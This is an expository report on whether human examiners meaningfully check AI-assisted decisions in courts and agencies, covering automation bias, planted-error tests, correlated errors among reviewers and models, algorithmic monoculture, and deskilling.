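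The trial did not test whether better reviews lead to better decisions about which papers to accept. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would have shown only that decisions were more lenient for one group, not whether they were more accurate.

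The tool also did little to correct factual mistakes in reviews. The researchers allowed it to point out a misunderstanding only when it could quote the part of the paper that proved the reviewer wrong, so it rarely did. Most of its suggestions asked reviewers to be more specific, which makes a criticism more useful to an author but not necessarily correct.

Conferences can test decisions more directly by having two committees judge the same papers independently, as NeurIPS, another AI conference, did in 2014. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. Repeating this with AI feedback for some pairs of committees and none for others would show whether the feedback makes decisions more consistent, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

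### How the trials compare

| Trial | Users | Tool and model | Comparison | Quality measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 law students | Recommendations with citations (GPT-4.1) | Randomly assigned students | Reference labels | 5.3 points more accurate, 25.9% faster |
| Mehmood and colleagues | 1,559 judges | Legal research and drafting (GPT-4 family) | Randomly assigned judges, but districts for court output | Appeals and an AI comparison of opinions | 6.3% more cases closed at median exposure, no clear change in quality |
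| Home Office | 60–75 asylum caseworkers in each phase | Interview summaries (based on GPT-4) | Groups within two available offices | Internal check of a sample of decisions | 32% less time per transcript, similar share of decisions approved |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Reviewers who wrote 44,831 reviews | Feedback on reviews (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Randomly assigned reviews | Blind comparison of 100 selected reviews | More revisions, no significant change in acceptance rate |

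The Los Angeles trial is the only one that measured accuracy directly and the only one whose decisions had no real consequences. Its students had an unhurried afternoon and a clear checklist, so their results are weak evidence of how AI assistance would affect an experienced judge weighing testimony. The Pakistani trial studied the relevant users but had no labels against which to measure accuracy. A trial that combined its random assignment with the Los Angeles labelling method would give much stronger evidence than either trial alone.

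All of these models are much weaker than those available in late 2026. GPT-5 far outperformed GPT-4.1 in Posner and Saran's test on the cap on damages, and developers have since released better models than GPT-5. The same Default Assistant software would probably make fewer mistakes with a current model. The effect on final decisions is harder to predict, because reviewers may check a tool less carefully when it is rarely wrong.

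## How can rubber-stamping be told apart from justified agreement?

If a tool is rarely wrong, a careful examiner and one who never opens the file will both agree with it nearly every time, but only the careful examiner can catch its errors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias can lead a patent examiner to act on bad advice, or to miss something because the tool didn't mention it. For example, an examiner who looks only at the documents an AI search returns may miss another document that defeats the patent, without having agreed to any recommendation.

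An examiner over-relies on the tool by accepting wrong advice on a case they would have got right alone, and under-relies on it by rejecting correct advice and getting the case wrong. An examiner who rubber-stamps 100 correct recommendations gets every case right, so the problem stays hidden until the tool is wrong. Over-reliance can also happen without rubber-stamping, for example when a plausible but wrong explanation persuades an examiner who has read the whole file.

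### Why an agreement rate is not enough

Suppose an AI tool is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and the examiner agrees with it in 95. The examiner's accuracy depends on which five recommendations they override.

| AI errors corrected | Correct advice overturned | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 95 |
| 3 | 2 | 91 |
| 0 | 5 | 85 |

If the examiner corrects $c$ errors and overturns $s$ correct recommendations, $90+c-s$ decisions are right, compared with 90 if the examiner signs everything unread. An examiner who improves on the tool and one who makes its results worse can therefore have the same 95% agreement rate.

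Some agreement is also coincidence. An examiner who is right 90% of the time alone, and whose errors are unrelated to the tool's, would agree with it in 82% of cases without ever seeing its advice. Raji and Liu therefore separate following a recommendation from reaching the same answer anyway. If an examiner would disagree with the tool in a share $D$ of cases when working alone, and gives way in a share $J$ of those, the agreement rate is

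$$1-D(1-J).$$

In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the risk score in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and in 24.5% when shown it. If seeing the score only ever moved the judge towards its recommendation, $1-J = 24.5/30.1$, so $J$ is about 19%. The judge agreed with the score in three quarters of cases when shown it, but switched to its recommendation in only about a fifth of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

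Agreement can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with the case. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little.

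### Decisions on the tool's mistakes

A more direct measure compares examiners who saw the tool's advice with examiners who didn't, using only cases where the tool is wrong. The comparison is necessary because the tool may fail on cases that people also find hard. Reference labels identify the wrong recommendations, and random assignment makes the two groups comparable.

Suppose the tool is right in 90% of cases. On those cases, unaided examiners are right 85% of the time and aided examiners 95%. On the tool's mistakes, unaided examiners are right 60% of the time and aided examiners 40%. Write $q$ for the tool's accuracy, $G$ for the gain where it is right and $L$ for the loss where it is wrong. The overall effect is

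$$qG-(1-q)L=0.9\times10-0.1\times20=7\text{ points}.$$

When the tool is wrong, aided examiners get 60% of cases wrong, but they would have got 40% wrong without it, so the tool is responsible for only 20 percentage points of their error rate. It improves decisions overall but harms some people whose cases it gets wrong.

Worledge and colleagues made a similar comparison in the Los Angeles trial. Students with the Default Assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students had answered correctly. This happened only a few times for each legal requirement, and the gains from following good advice outweighed these errors.

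The tool's accuracy rates imply roughly 100 wrong recommendations in 1,428, which is too few for a precise estimate. They range from about four on sworn declarations to about 27 on last payment dates. The trial also compared different students, so an aided student's mistake on a question that an unaided student got right may partly reflect a difference in ability. The website automatically marked a requirement as satisfied if a student hadn't finished it within ten minutes. A student who ran out of time on a defect that the tool had missed would look like one who had trusted the tool. The trial lasted one session, so it can't show whether reliance grows with months of use.

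### Planting known errors

The better a tool is, the fewer mistakes there are to study. If it is wrong in two of every 100 files, an audit of 100 files gives an examiner only about two chances to catch an error. An evaluator can solve this by planting errors in test files, such as by changing a date in an AI summary or removing the most damaging document from a list of search results. Each planted error must be one that a careful reviewer could find with the materials and time available.

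Suppose an examiner normally catches a share $c$ of errors like the planted ones. If the chances of catching each error are independent, the examiner will miss all $n$ planted errors with probability $(1-c)^n$. An examiner who normally catches 30% of errors would miss ten in a row with probability $0.7^{10}$, or just under 3%. Ten straight misses would therefore be good evidence that the examiner's review is weak, but two or three would not.

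Test files also need to include sound AI output, because an examiner who rejects everything will catch every planted error. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) illustrate the problem by testing AI models. They found over 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated citations, and used the kinds of mistakes in them to plant errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, the best of the five models they tested, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines errors caught with false alarms, was only 55%. These figures imply that about three in five of its warnings were false. The same kind of test could show whether judges' staff do better.

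Planting too many errors could change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge trusts a tool less after seeing it make mistakes. An evaluator can reduce this problem by keeping planted errors rare and telling examiners what they missed only at the end of the test.

### Changing the recommendation

Another test is to show some examiners a recommendation to grant and others a recommendation to refuse, in otherwise identical files. If 80% grant after the first and 30% after the second, the recommendation has changed the decision in at least half of the reviews. That may be reasonable in a close case, where an examiner has good reason to give weight to a usually reliable tool. But if the file plainly requires refusal, a large difference between the two groups suggests rubber-stamping. Deliberately wrong advice should be used only in test files.

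Real courts sometimes provide a similar comparison. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. For example, a judge who follows an algorithm's advice to release someone may expect less blame if things go wrong, which is a reason to agree that is unrelated to accuracy.

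Virginia's courts began using a risk score in the early 2000s to help judges divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cutoff for a diversion recommendation with people just above it. The two groups had nearly the same risk, but those just below were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but they did not follow it automatically, since they diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

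US immigration officers may have deferred heavily to a tool that recommended whether to detain people. The law article *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. Recommendations to detain then became much more common, but officers became only slightly more likely to override them. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. This looks like rubber-stamping, because changing the software did not make the people any more dangerous. However, officers may have been following a tougher detention policy that they would have applied even without the tool.

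Recommendations can also change how much evidence people require before saying yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants who saw recommendations required less evidence than those who didn't. Experts were better than non-experts at telling the cases apart, but their evidence threshold shifted just as much. Overall accuracy can stay the same despite such a shift if false negatives fall as much as false positives rise, so evaluators should report true and false positive rates separately.

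### Why review time is weak evidence

Agencies can easily log how long an examiner keeps a file open, but a short review isn't necessarily careless. In Los Angeles, students with the tool were both faster and more accurate. A file may also stay open longer only because the examiner took a phone call. Review time is informative mainly when it is extremely short, since nobody can check a 55-page file against seven legal requirements in ten seconds.

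It may be more useful to compare the effort of agreeing with that of disagreeing. The International AI Safety Report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. An office that lets examiners approve a draft with one click but requires a written explanation for every change may encourage the same behaviour.

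### Do citations to the file help?

Citations let an examiner check a recommendation without searching the whole file. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment that gave 308 US adults hard yes-or-no questions with AI answers, half of them deliberately wrong. The experiment also varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

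| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a safeguard should do. But people agreed with wrong answers that had both an explanation and sources almost as often as with wrong answers that had neither. The Default Assistant also provides both, although its links to highlighted passages in the file should be easier to check than web pages.

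Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who were offered sources but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Even those who clicked accepted most wrong answers, so a log of opened citations is poor evidence of effective review. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

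These results come from members of the public answering questions chosen for their difficulty, with sources that were real and mostly accurate. Examiners have more expertise and more at stake, but their tools may cite less reliably. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews evidence that chatbots can misrepresent or invent the sources they cite, and that people often don't check. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examined the internal workings of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that whether it added a citation depended heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the document and the question mentioned the same names. A citation may therefore create an "illusion of verifiability", in the paper's phrase, although larger models may work differently.

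The Default Assistant's automatic check guards against invented quotations, but a genuine quotation can still mislead. The tool might correctly quote a payment date from the complaint and miss a bank statement, 40 pages later, that shows a different one. An examiner who checks only the quotation will approve the mistake. An office could measure how much citations help by removing them from a random half of its test files and comparing how many planted errors examiners catch with and without them.

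### When people defer too little

Automation bias may be less common among experts than early experiments suggested. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who knew little about the task and had little stake in the result. Evidence of the bias was much weaker in studies of experts doing their own kind of work, which included all four studies that did not find it.

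Bail judges seem to have the opposite problem. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

To judge whether these overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 15% of those released miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Nobody knows how all of those 80 would behave, because judges jail some of them. But cases reach judges almost at random, so researchers can learn from other judges' decisions about similar low-scoring defendants. If judges who release 90% of that group see misconduct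 in 11% of those released, and judges who release 95% see it in 11.5%, extending the line to 100% gives 12%. With $M_j$ for the judge's misconduct rate and $M_{s(j)}$ for the algorithm's at the same release rate, the effect of the judge's overrides is

$$M_j-M_{s(j)}=15\%-12\%=3\text{ points}.$$

In the real data, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 points on average. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance. Without random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

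The better judges didn't override more often. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the top 10% reliably, so a court couldn't reserve the power to override for those judges. The judges also had little chance to add anything, because they generally decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. An examiner who has studied a full patent file might have better reasons to disagree with a tool.

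An override may also reflect an aim different from the tool's. The city's bail judges could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar whether the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. Sentencing judges have wider discretion. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were systematically lenient to young defendants despite their high risk scores, in line with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for mercy. The tool raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by four percentage points relative to older defendants, but would have raised it by 15 points if judges had followed it fully.

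Some of these overrides reflect mercy rather than poor prediction, so they should not all be counted as under-reliance. But others are much harder to defend. In the courts that responded most to the tool, judges were more likely to be lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores.

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and no change in the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a more favourable study of over 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which low-risk offenders got much less jail time. Both results could be right, because Stevenson and Doleac also found shorter sentences for people with low scores, offset by longer ones for people with high scores. In the published version of their study, they estimate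 that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

### How much protection does human oversight provide?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies ask, since they often follow bad advice and override good advice. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. They make flawed tools seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those tools cause.

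The bail study supports the first part of this argument. The judges freely overrode the algorithm, so they were not rubber-stamping, but about nine in ten of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The Los Angeles trial is evidence against the argument, because students caught most of the tool's mistakes. The tasks may explain the difference. A reviewer can compare a payment date with a bank statement in seconds, but a judge has no document that shows whether a defendant will return to court. Green's claim is therefore more convincing for predictions than for facts that an examiner can check in the file.

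Green's second point holds even where examiners review carefully. An examiner sees one case at a time and may never notice that a tool is too harsh across thousands of them. The power to override a tool also doesn't settle whether an agency should use it at all. Yet Spatola (2026) notes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review remains the default safeguard in US policy.

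Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval before adopting it. People could still take part in decisions, and the evidence suggests they are worth keeping for checkable facts. But an agency that presents its examiners as a safeguard should measure what share of the tool's mistakes they catch, because the rest will end up in decisions signed by an official.

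## Do examiners who share a tool make the same mistakes?

Agencies seldom count on one examiner to catch every error. A supervisor, quality reviewer or appeals judge may look at the case again, and this second review works best when the reviewer tends to make different mistakes from the examiner. If both use the same AI tool, it may mislead them on the same cases.

### How second review can weaken while reviewers improve

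*Error correlation* is the degree to which two reviewers err on the same cases more often than independent errors would produce. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they make exactly the same errors. If the reviewers get shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of their cases wrong and the correlation is $\rho$, the share that both get wrong is

$$P(\text{both err})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

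The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study AI models that check each other, but it works equally well for people.

Suppose two reviewers working alone each err on 10% of cases, independently of each other. Both err on $0.1\times0.1=1\%$. A shared tool then halves each one's error rate to 5% but raises the correlation to 0.6. Both now err on

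$$0.05\times0.05+0.6\times0.05\times0.95\approx3.1\%.$$

In 1,000 cases, the first reviewer used to make 100 mistakes, and the second got 90 of those cases right. Now the first makes 50 mistakes, and the second gets only 19 of those cases right. Each reviewer has improved, but second review catches a smaller share of the first reviewer's mistakes. If the office fixes a mistake whenever the two disagree, 31 mistakes now survive, up from 10. An office with only one reviewer per case would still benefit, because its error rate would fall from 10% to 5%.

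Agreement between the reviewers also becomes less trustworthy. When they agree, they are now wrong 3.2% of the time, up from 1.2%. Yet they agree more often, on 96% of cases instead of 82%, which an office might take as a sign of quality.

The result depends on how independent the reviewers were before the tool arrived. Reviewers make some of the same mistakes without any software because some files confuse everyone. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.3, both would have erred on 3.7% of cases without the tool, so 3.1% with it would be an improvement. In this example, the tool weakens second review only if the original correlation was below about 0.23, so an evaluator has to measure that correlation.

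Examiners who share a tool can make the same mistakes without consulting each other. Suppose the tool is wrong in 6% of cases, and each of two examiners accepts 72% of its mistakes and errs on 0.7% of the other cases. Each examiner then errs on about 5% of cases, and both err on roughly $0.06\times0.72^2\approx3.1\%$. If each accepted only 40% of the tool's mistakes, both would err on about 1%, the same as without the tool. These figures hold only if the examiners catch the tool's mistakes independently. A mistake that looks plausible to one will often look plausible to the other, so the real overlap may be larger.

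The Social Security Administration uses Insight, its quality-checking tool, on both draft decisions and appeals. If Insight fails to flag a problem in the draft, appeals staff who rely on its alerts will probably get no warning either. Likewise, if a patent examiner's AI search doesn't return a relevant document, a quality reviewer who repeats the search may not find it either.

Checking with AI can also hide shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had one language model grade other models' answers. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

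### What cases with several judges reveal

Random case assignment can show whether examiners' grant rates become more alike after a tool arrives, but not why. Suppose ten patent examiners with comparable applications grant between 40% and 70% of them before the tool arrives, and all grant about 55% a year later. If 55 of every 100 applications deserve a patent, the examiners may now be granting exactly the right ones. But they would also grant 55% if they all made the same 20 mistakes per 100 applications, granting ten bad ones because the tool misses Japanese documents and refusing ten good ones because it matches them with irrelevant patents.

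To tell greater consistency from a shared bias, researchers need several examiners to decide the same case, and reference labels to show who was right. Courts with panels of judges provide shared cases but not labels. In *Monotonicity among Judges*, Sigstad studied courts in Brazil and the United States, among others. Two judges in São Paulo, Castro and Coelho, heard 59 criminal appeals together. Coelho was stricter in 14% of them and Castro in 3%, so they disagreed in 17%. If they had heard separate sets of cases, researchers would have seen only a net difference of about 11 points.

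Such reversals, in which a judge takes a harder line than a colleague who is usually stricter, are common. At least one occurred in 35% of the 1,306 cases that five São Paulo judges decided together. The figure was 42% for the nine US Supreme Court justices. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) gives the possible reason that a judge who is tough on drug offences may be lenient on white-collar crime. Sigstad also treated each vote as if it came from a separate case and ran the tests that researchers use when they see only one judge per case. These tests could not establish that any reversals had occurred.

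Panels have a serious weakness, though, because judges influence each other. In São Paulo, the judge assigned a case writes a preliminary opinion and votes first. Those first votes imply that two judges deciding separately would disagree on at least 7% of appeals, but judges on the same panel disagree on only 0.6%. Having a colleague who is ten percentage points stricter makes a judge 3.5 percentage points more likely to side with the prosecution. A second reviewer who reads the first one's decision may defer in the same way, so a study of shared errors has to keep reviewers from seeing each other's decisions.

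*Testing Identifying Assumptions in Examiner IV Designs* (Sigstad, Uhl and Šoltés, 2026) describes a registered plan to ask up to 250 Polish prosecutors to recommend sentences in four written cases each, without contact with one another. Some prosecutors would see only shoplifting cases and others a mixture of crimes. This should show whether reversals like those in São Paulo occur only between different types of crime or also among cases of the same type. The experiment doesn't involve AI, but researchers could adapt it by giving a random half of the prosecutors an AI tool.

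### A double-decision study

In a double-decision study, two examiners decide the same file without seeing each other's work. In some pairs both examiners have the tool, in some neither does, and in mixed pairs only one does. An office can get all three kinds of pair from one file by giving it to four randomly chosen examiners, two with the tool and two without. Reviewers who don't use the tool then produce a reference label for the file. The table shows what the office would find in 1,000 files if the earlier example were true and the errors in mixed pairs were independent.

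| Pair | Mistakes by each examiner | Both wrong | Both wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the tool | 100 and 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Both have the tool | 50 and 50 | 31 | 2.5 |
| Only one has the tool | 50 and 100 | 5 | 5 |

Here the mixed pairs let the fewest mistakes through, even though one member of each pair is less accurate. An office with these results should give the tool to the first examiner and let the second work without it. But if both members of the mixed pairs were wrong in 30 files instead of five, taking the tool away from the second examiner would achieve little, because the aided examiners would mostly be making mistakes on cases that unaided people also get wrong.

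The office has to label files on which the examiners agree as well as those on which they disagree. Checking only the disagreements would take less work, but it would miss every shared error in a yes-or-no decision, because two examiners who are both wrong give the same answer.

Shared errors are rare, so the study needs many files. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the shared-error rate from 1% to 3.1%, the office would need about 700 files, or more if each examiner's errors tend to cluster. With four examiners per file, they would make 2,800 decisions. For default judgments, at four minutes each, this would take about 190 hours, not counting labelling. For patent applications, at 20 hours each, it would take 56,000 hours, so a patent office would need to test a narrower question here too.

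### Do different AI models fail on the same cases?

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that giving second reviewers a tool from another company will prevent fewer shared errors than an agency might expect.

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on a public set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Random choice is a low baseline, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. Errors in the answer key could also exaggerate the pattern, since accurate models would all give the right answer and the scoring would count it as a shared mistake.

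In Spiro (2026), *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about real events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. However, forecast errors can correlate without any shared misunderstanding. If two forecasters answered "50%" to everything, their errors would have a correlation of 1 because they would be identical on every question. The 0.77 is therefore not comparable with the 0.6 in the example of two reviewers.

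Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 models on five sets of true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the two models still both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The formula for two reviewers explains why, since joint errors depend on how often each model errs as well as on the correlation. A more accurate second tool may therefore help more than one from a different company.

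The same study offers a way to detect some shared errors without labels. Researchers ask both models about two opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must both be wrong about one of them. Suppose both models accept the false statement in ten of 100 such pairs, and in six of those ten they also accept the true one. The check finds those six shared errors. It misses the other four, where both models accept only the false statement, because without labels this looks the same as both accepting only the true one.

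Shared errors may make up a growing proportion of mistakes as models improve. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for expert services, assumes that progress removes each model's individual errors faster than the errors models share. Kim and colleagues' results support this assumption, but their models and Spiro's are now old. Even if the assumption is right, the number of shared errors could still fall.

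### What happens when people share a tool?

Direct evidence on officials who decide cases is scarce, and the closest studies concern doctors reading scans. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, clinicians became much better at telling normal from abnormal images with an AI tool, and agreement between them rose from 26% to 72%. When the tool missed an abnormality, they agreed with it 70% of the time. If two clinicians each did so independently, both would miss about half of the abnormalities that the tool missed. But some of the abnormalities that the tool missed were probably hard to see, and the clinicians might have missed them without it.

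Radiologists resisted a tool's mistakes better in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which studied children with brittle bones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about each examination rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with the tool. At least five radiologists, a majority, contradicted the tool on 86 findings, and they were right about 76 of them. Experts who share a tool can therefore still overrule it together, but these findings don't measure how often most of the radiologists accepted the tool's mistakes, because they exclude those cases.

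Second readers may be more sceptical when they know that the first opinion came from a machine. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that the odds of a correct final decision after a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. In most offices, a second reviewer sees a decision signed by a colleague and may not know how much of it came from a tool, so telling reviewers could make them more careful.

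Spiro also tested whether AI errors had spread to skilled human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards those of the models. But they were also moving towards the truth, and after accounting for this, Spiro found no significant influence from AI. This is weak evidence that AI errors don't spread to experts, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and nobody knows how many of the forecasters consulted AI.

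### Can a shared tool make the whole system worse?

Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than each person who adopts it.

In one model, two firms take turns hiring from the same pool. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks them correctly 70% of the time and at random otherwise. If each firm uses its own evaluator, their two hires are worth a combined 13.675 on average. If both use one algorithm that ranks correctly 73% of the time, the total is 13.65. When the algorithm is wrong, the second firm chooses from the same faulty ranking, while an independent evaluator might have spotted a good candidate the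 first firm passed over. Each firm still does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both end up slightly worse off than if they had kept their own evaluators.

The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks correctly at least 73.5% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk. The result applies only indirectly to adjudication, because examiners don't compete for cases. If one examiner decides each case, a more accurate tool that everyone follows raises overall accuracy. Monoculture becomes a problem for accuracy when an agency relies on one decision to correct another.

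Sharing a tool can also concentrate mistakes on the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if failures were independent. In the example of two reviewers, the ratio rises from 1 to $3.1/0.25\approx12$. In the paper's experiments, training models for different tasks on data about the same people generally produced a higher ratio than using data about different people. Building models on a shared, general-purpose AI model had mixed effects and sometimes lowered the ratio. The concentration was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss someone whom every decision-maker fails.

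Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs. When 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen language model ranked highest, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had independently picked a quarter at random, the figure would have been $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. But random selection isn't the ideal, because firms that wanted the same skills and judged them perfectly would all reject the same 75%.

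In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that fears of exclusion are exaggerated. If there are 90 jobs for 100 people, ten will be left without one whether firms use one algorithm or many. They accept that this reply fails when everyone above a fixed standard succeeds, as in adjudication. One disability claim doesn't have to fail for another to succeed, so if the same tool fails a valid claimant at every level, the total number of people wrongly denied rises. But independent mistakes also give weak claims more chances. If each examiner wrongly grants 10% of weak claims, someone with a weak claim who can apply four times has a 34% chance of success.

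Applicants may also learn to exploit the weaknesses of a shared tool. If a search tool depends heavily on wording, for example, a patent applicant could describe an old device in unusual terms so that earlier patents don't appear. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can also game one of several algorithms and apply only where it is used. But applicants usually can't choose their examiner, so a trick that gets past one search method would work only some of the time if examiners used different methods, but could work on every application if they all used the same tool.

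### The luck of the draw

Without a common tool, an applicant's outcome depends more on who decides the case. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, uses successive decisions on the same cases to estimate that judges would disagree on at least 17% of appeals, which is a lot when they approve only 14% on average. Two refugees with equally strong claims can get opposite answers because they were assigned different judges, which is unjust in itself.

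Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. This could justify a lottery for a single donated kidney, but not random disagreement about asylum or disability benefits, because the agency can grant every valid claim. A common tool that brings examiners closer to the right answer therefore makes the system fairer as well as more accurate.

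A shared tool's mistakes may also be easier to find and fix. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination is easier to detect when results depend on one algorithm instead of many. If the patent office discovers that its search tool misses Japanese documents, it can fix the tool and use its logs to find the affected applications. It can't do this for thousands of unrelated mistakes by individual examiners. But someone has to discover the problem first, and reviewers who depend on the same tool are badly placed to do so.

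Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining several algorithms into one shared algorithm, which could treat people consistently while cancelling out some errors. They doubt that this is always practical, and it would help less because current language models are similar. An agency could instead give all its first-stage examiners the same tool and have second reviewers reach their own answer before seeing its output. Some luck would remain at the review stage, but claimants whom the tool had failed would have their cases independently reconsidered.

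## Do examiners lose skill when they rely on AI?

A second reviewer who decides a case before seeing the tool's output is a useful safeguard only if they can still decide cases well without it. Many people fear that long-term use of AI will erode this skill. The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from doctors and students.

### Three problems with one name

People use the word "deskilling" for three different problems. Established examiners may lose an ability they no longer practise. Newcomers who have always had the AI tool may never acquire that ability. And examiners may try less hard while the tool is on, even though their ability is intact.

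Comparing trainees with their own past can hide the tool's effect on their skill, because they would have improved without it. Suppose a trainee who uses the tool decides 60% of files correctly on arrival and 70% a year later, both times without its help. If trainees who never had the tool reach 78% in the same year, the tool has held the trainee's skill back by eight points. This comparison works better for examiners with 20 years' experience, whose skill would probably have stayed about the same without the tool.

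The remedies differ too. Established examiners may need regular practice without the tool, while newcomers may need to learn the job before they start using the tool. Neither remedy would help much with reduced effort, a form of automation bias that should fade soon after the tool is switched off.

### Four effects of the same tool

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring these problems by separating the effects of past and present access to the tool. Suppose an office has four groups of examiners with comparable files.

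| Had the tool until now? | Has the tool now? | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 80% |
| No | Yes | 88% |
| Yes | Yes | 86% |
| Yes | No | 76% |

$Y_{ab}$ is a group's accuracy, where $a$ is 1 if its examiners had the tool until now and $b$ is 1 if they have it now. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects.

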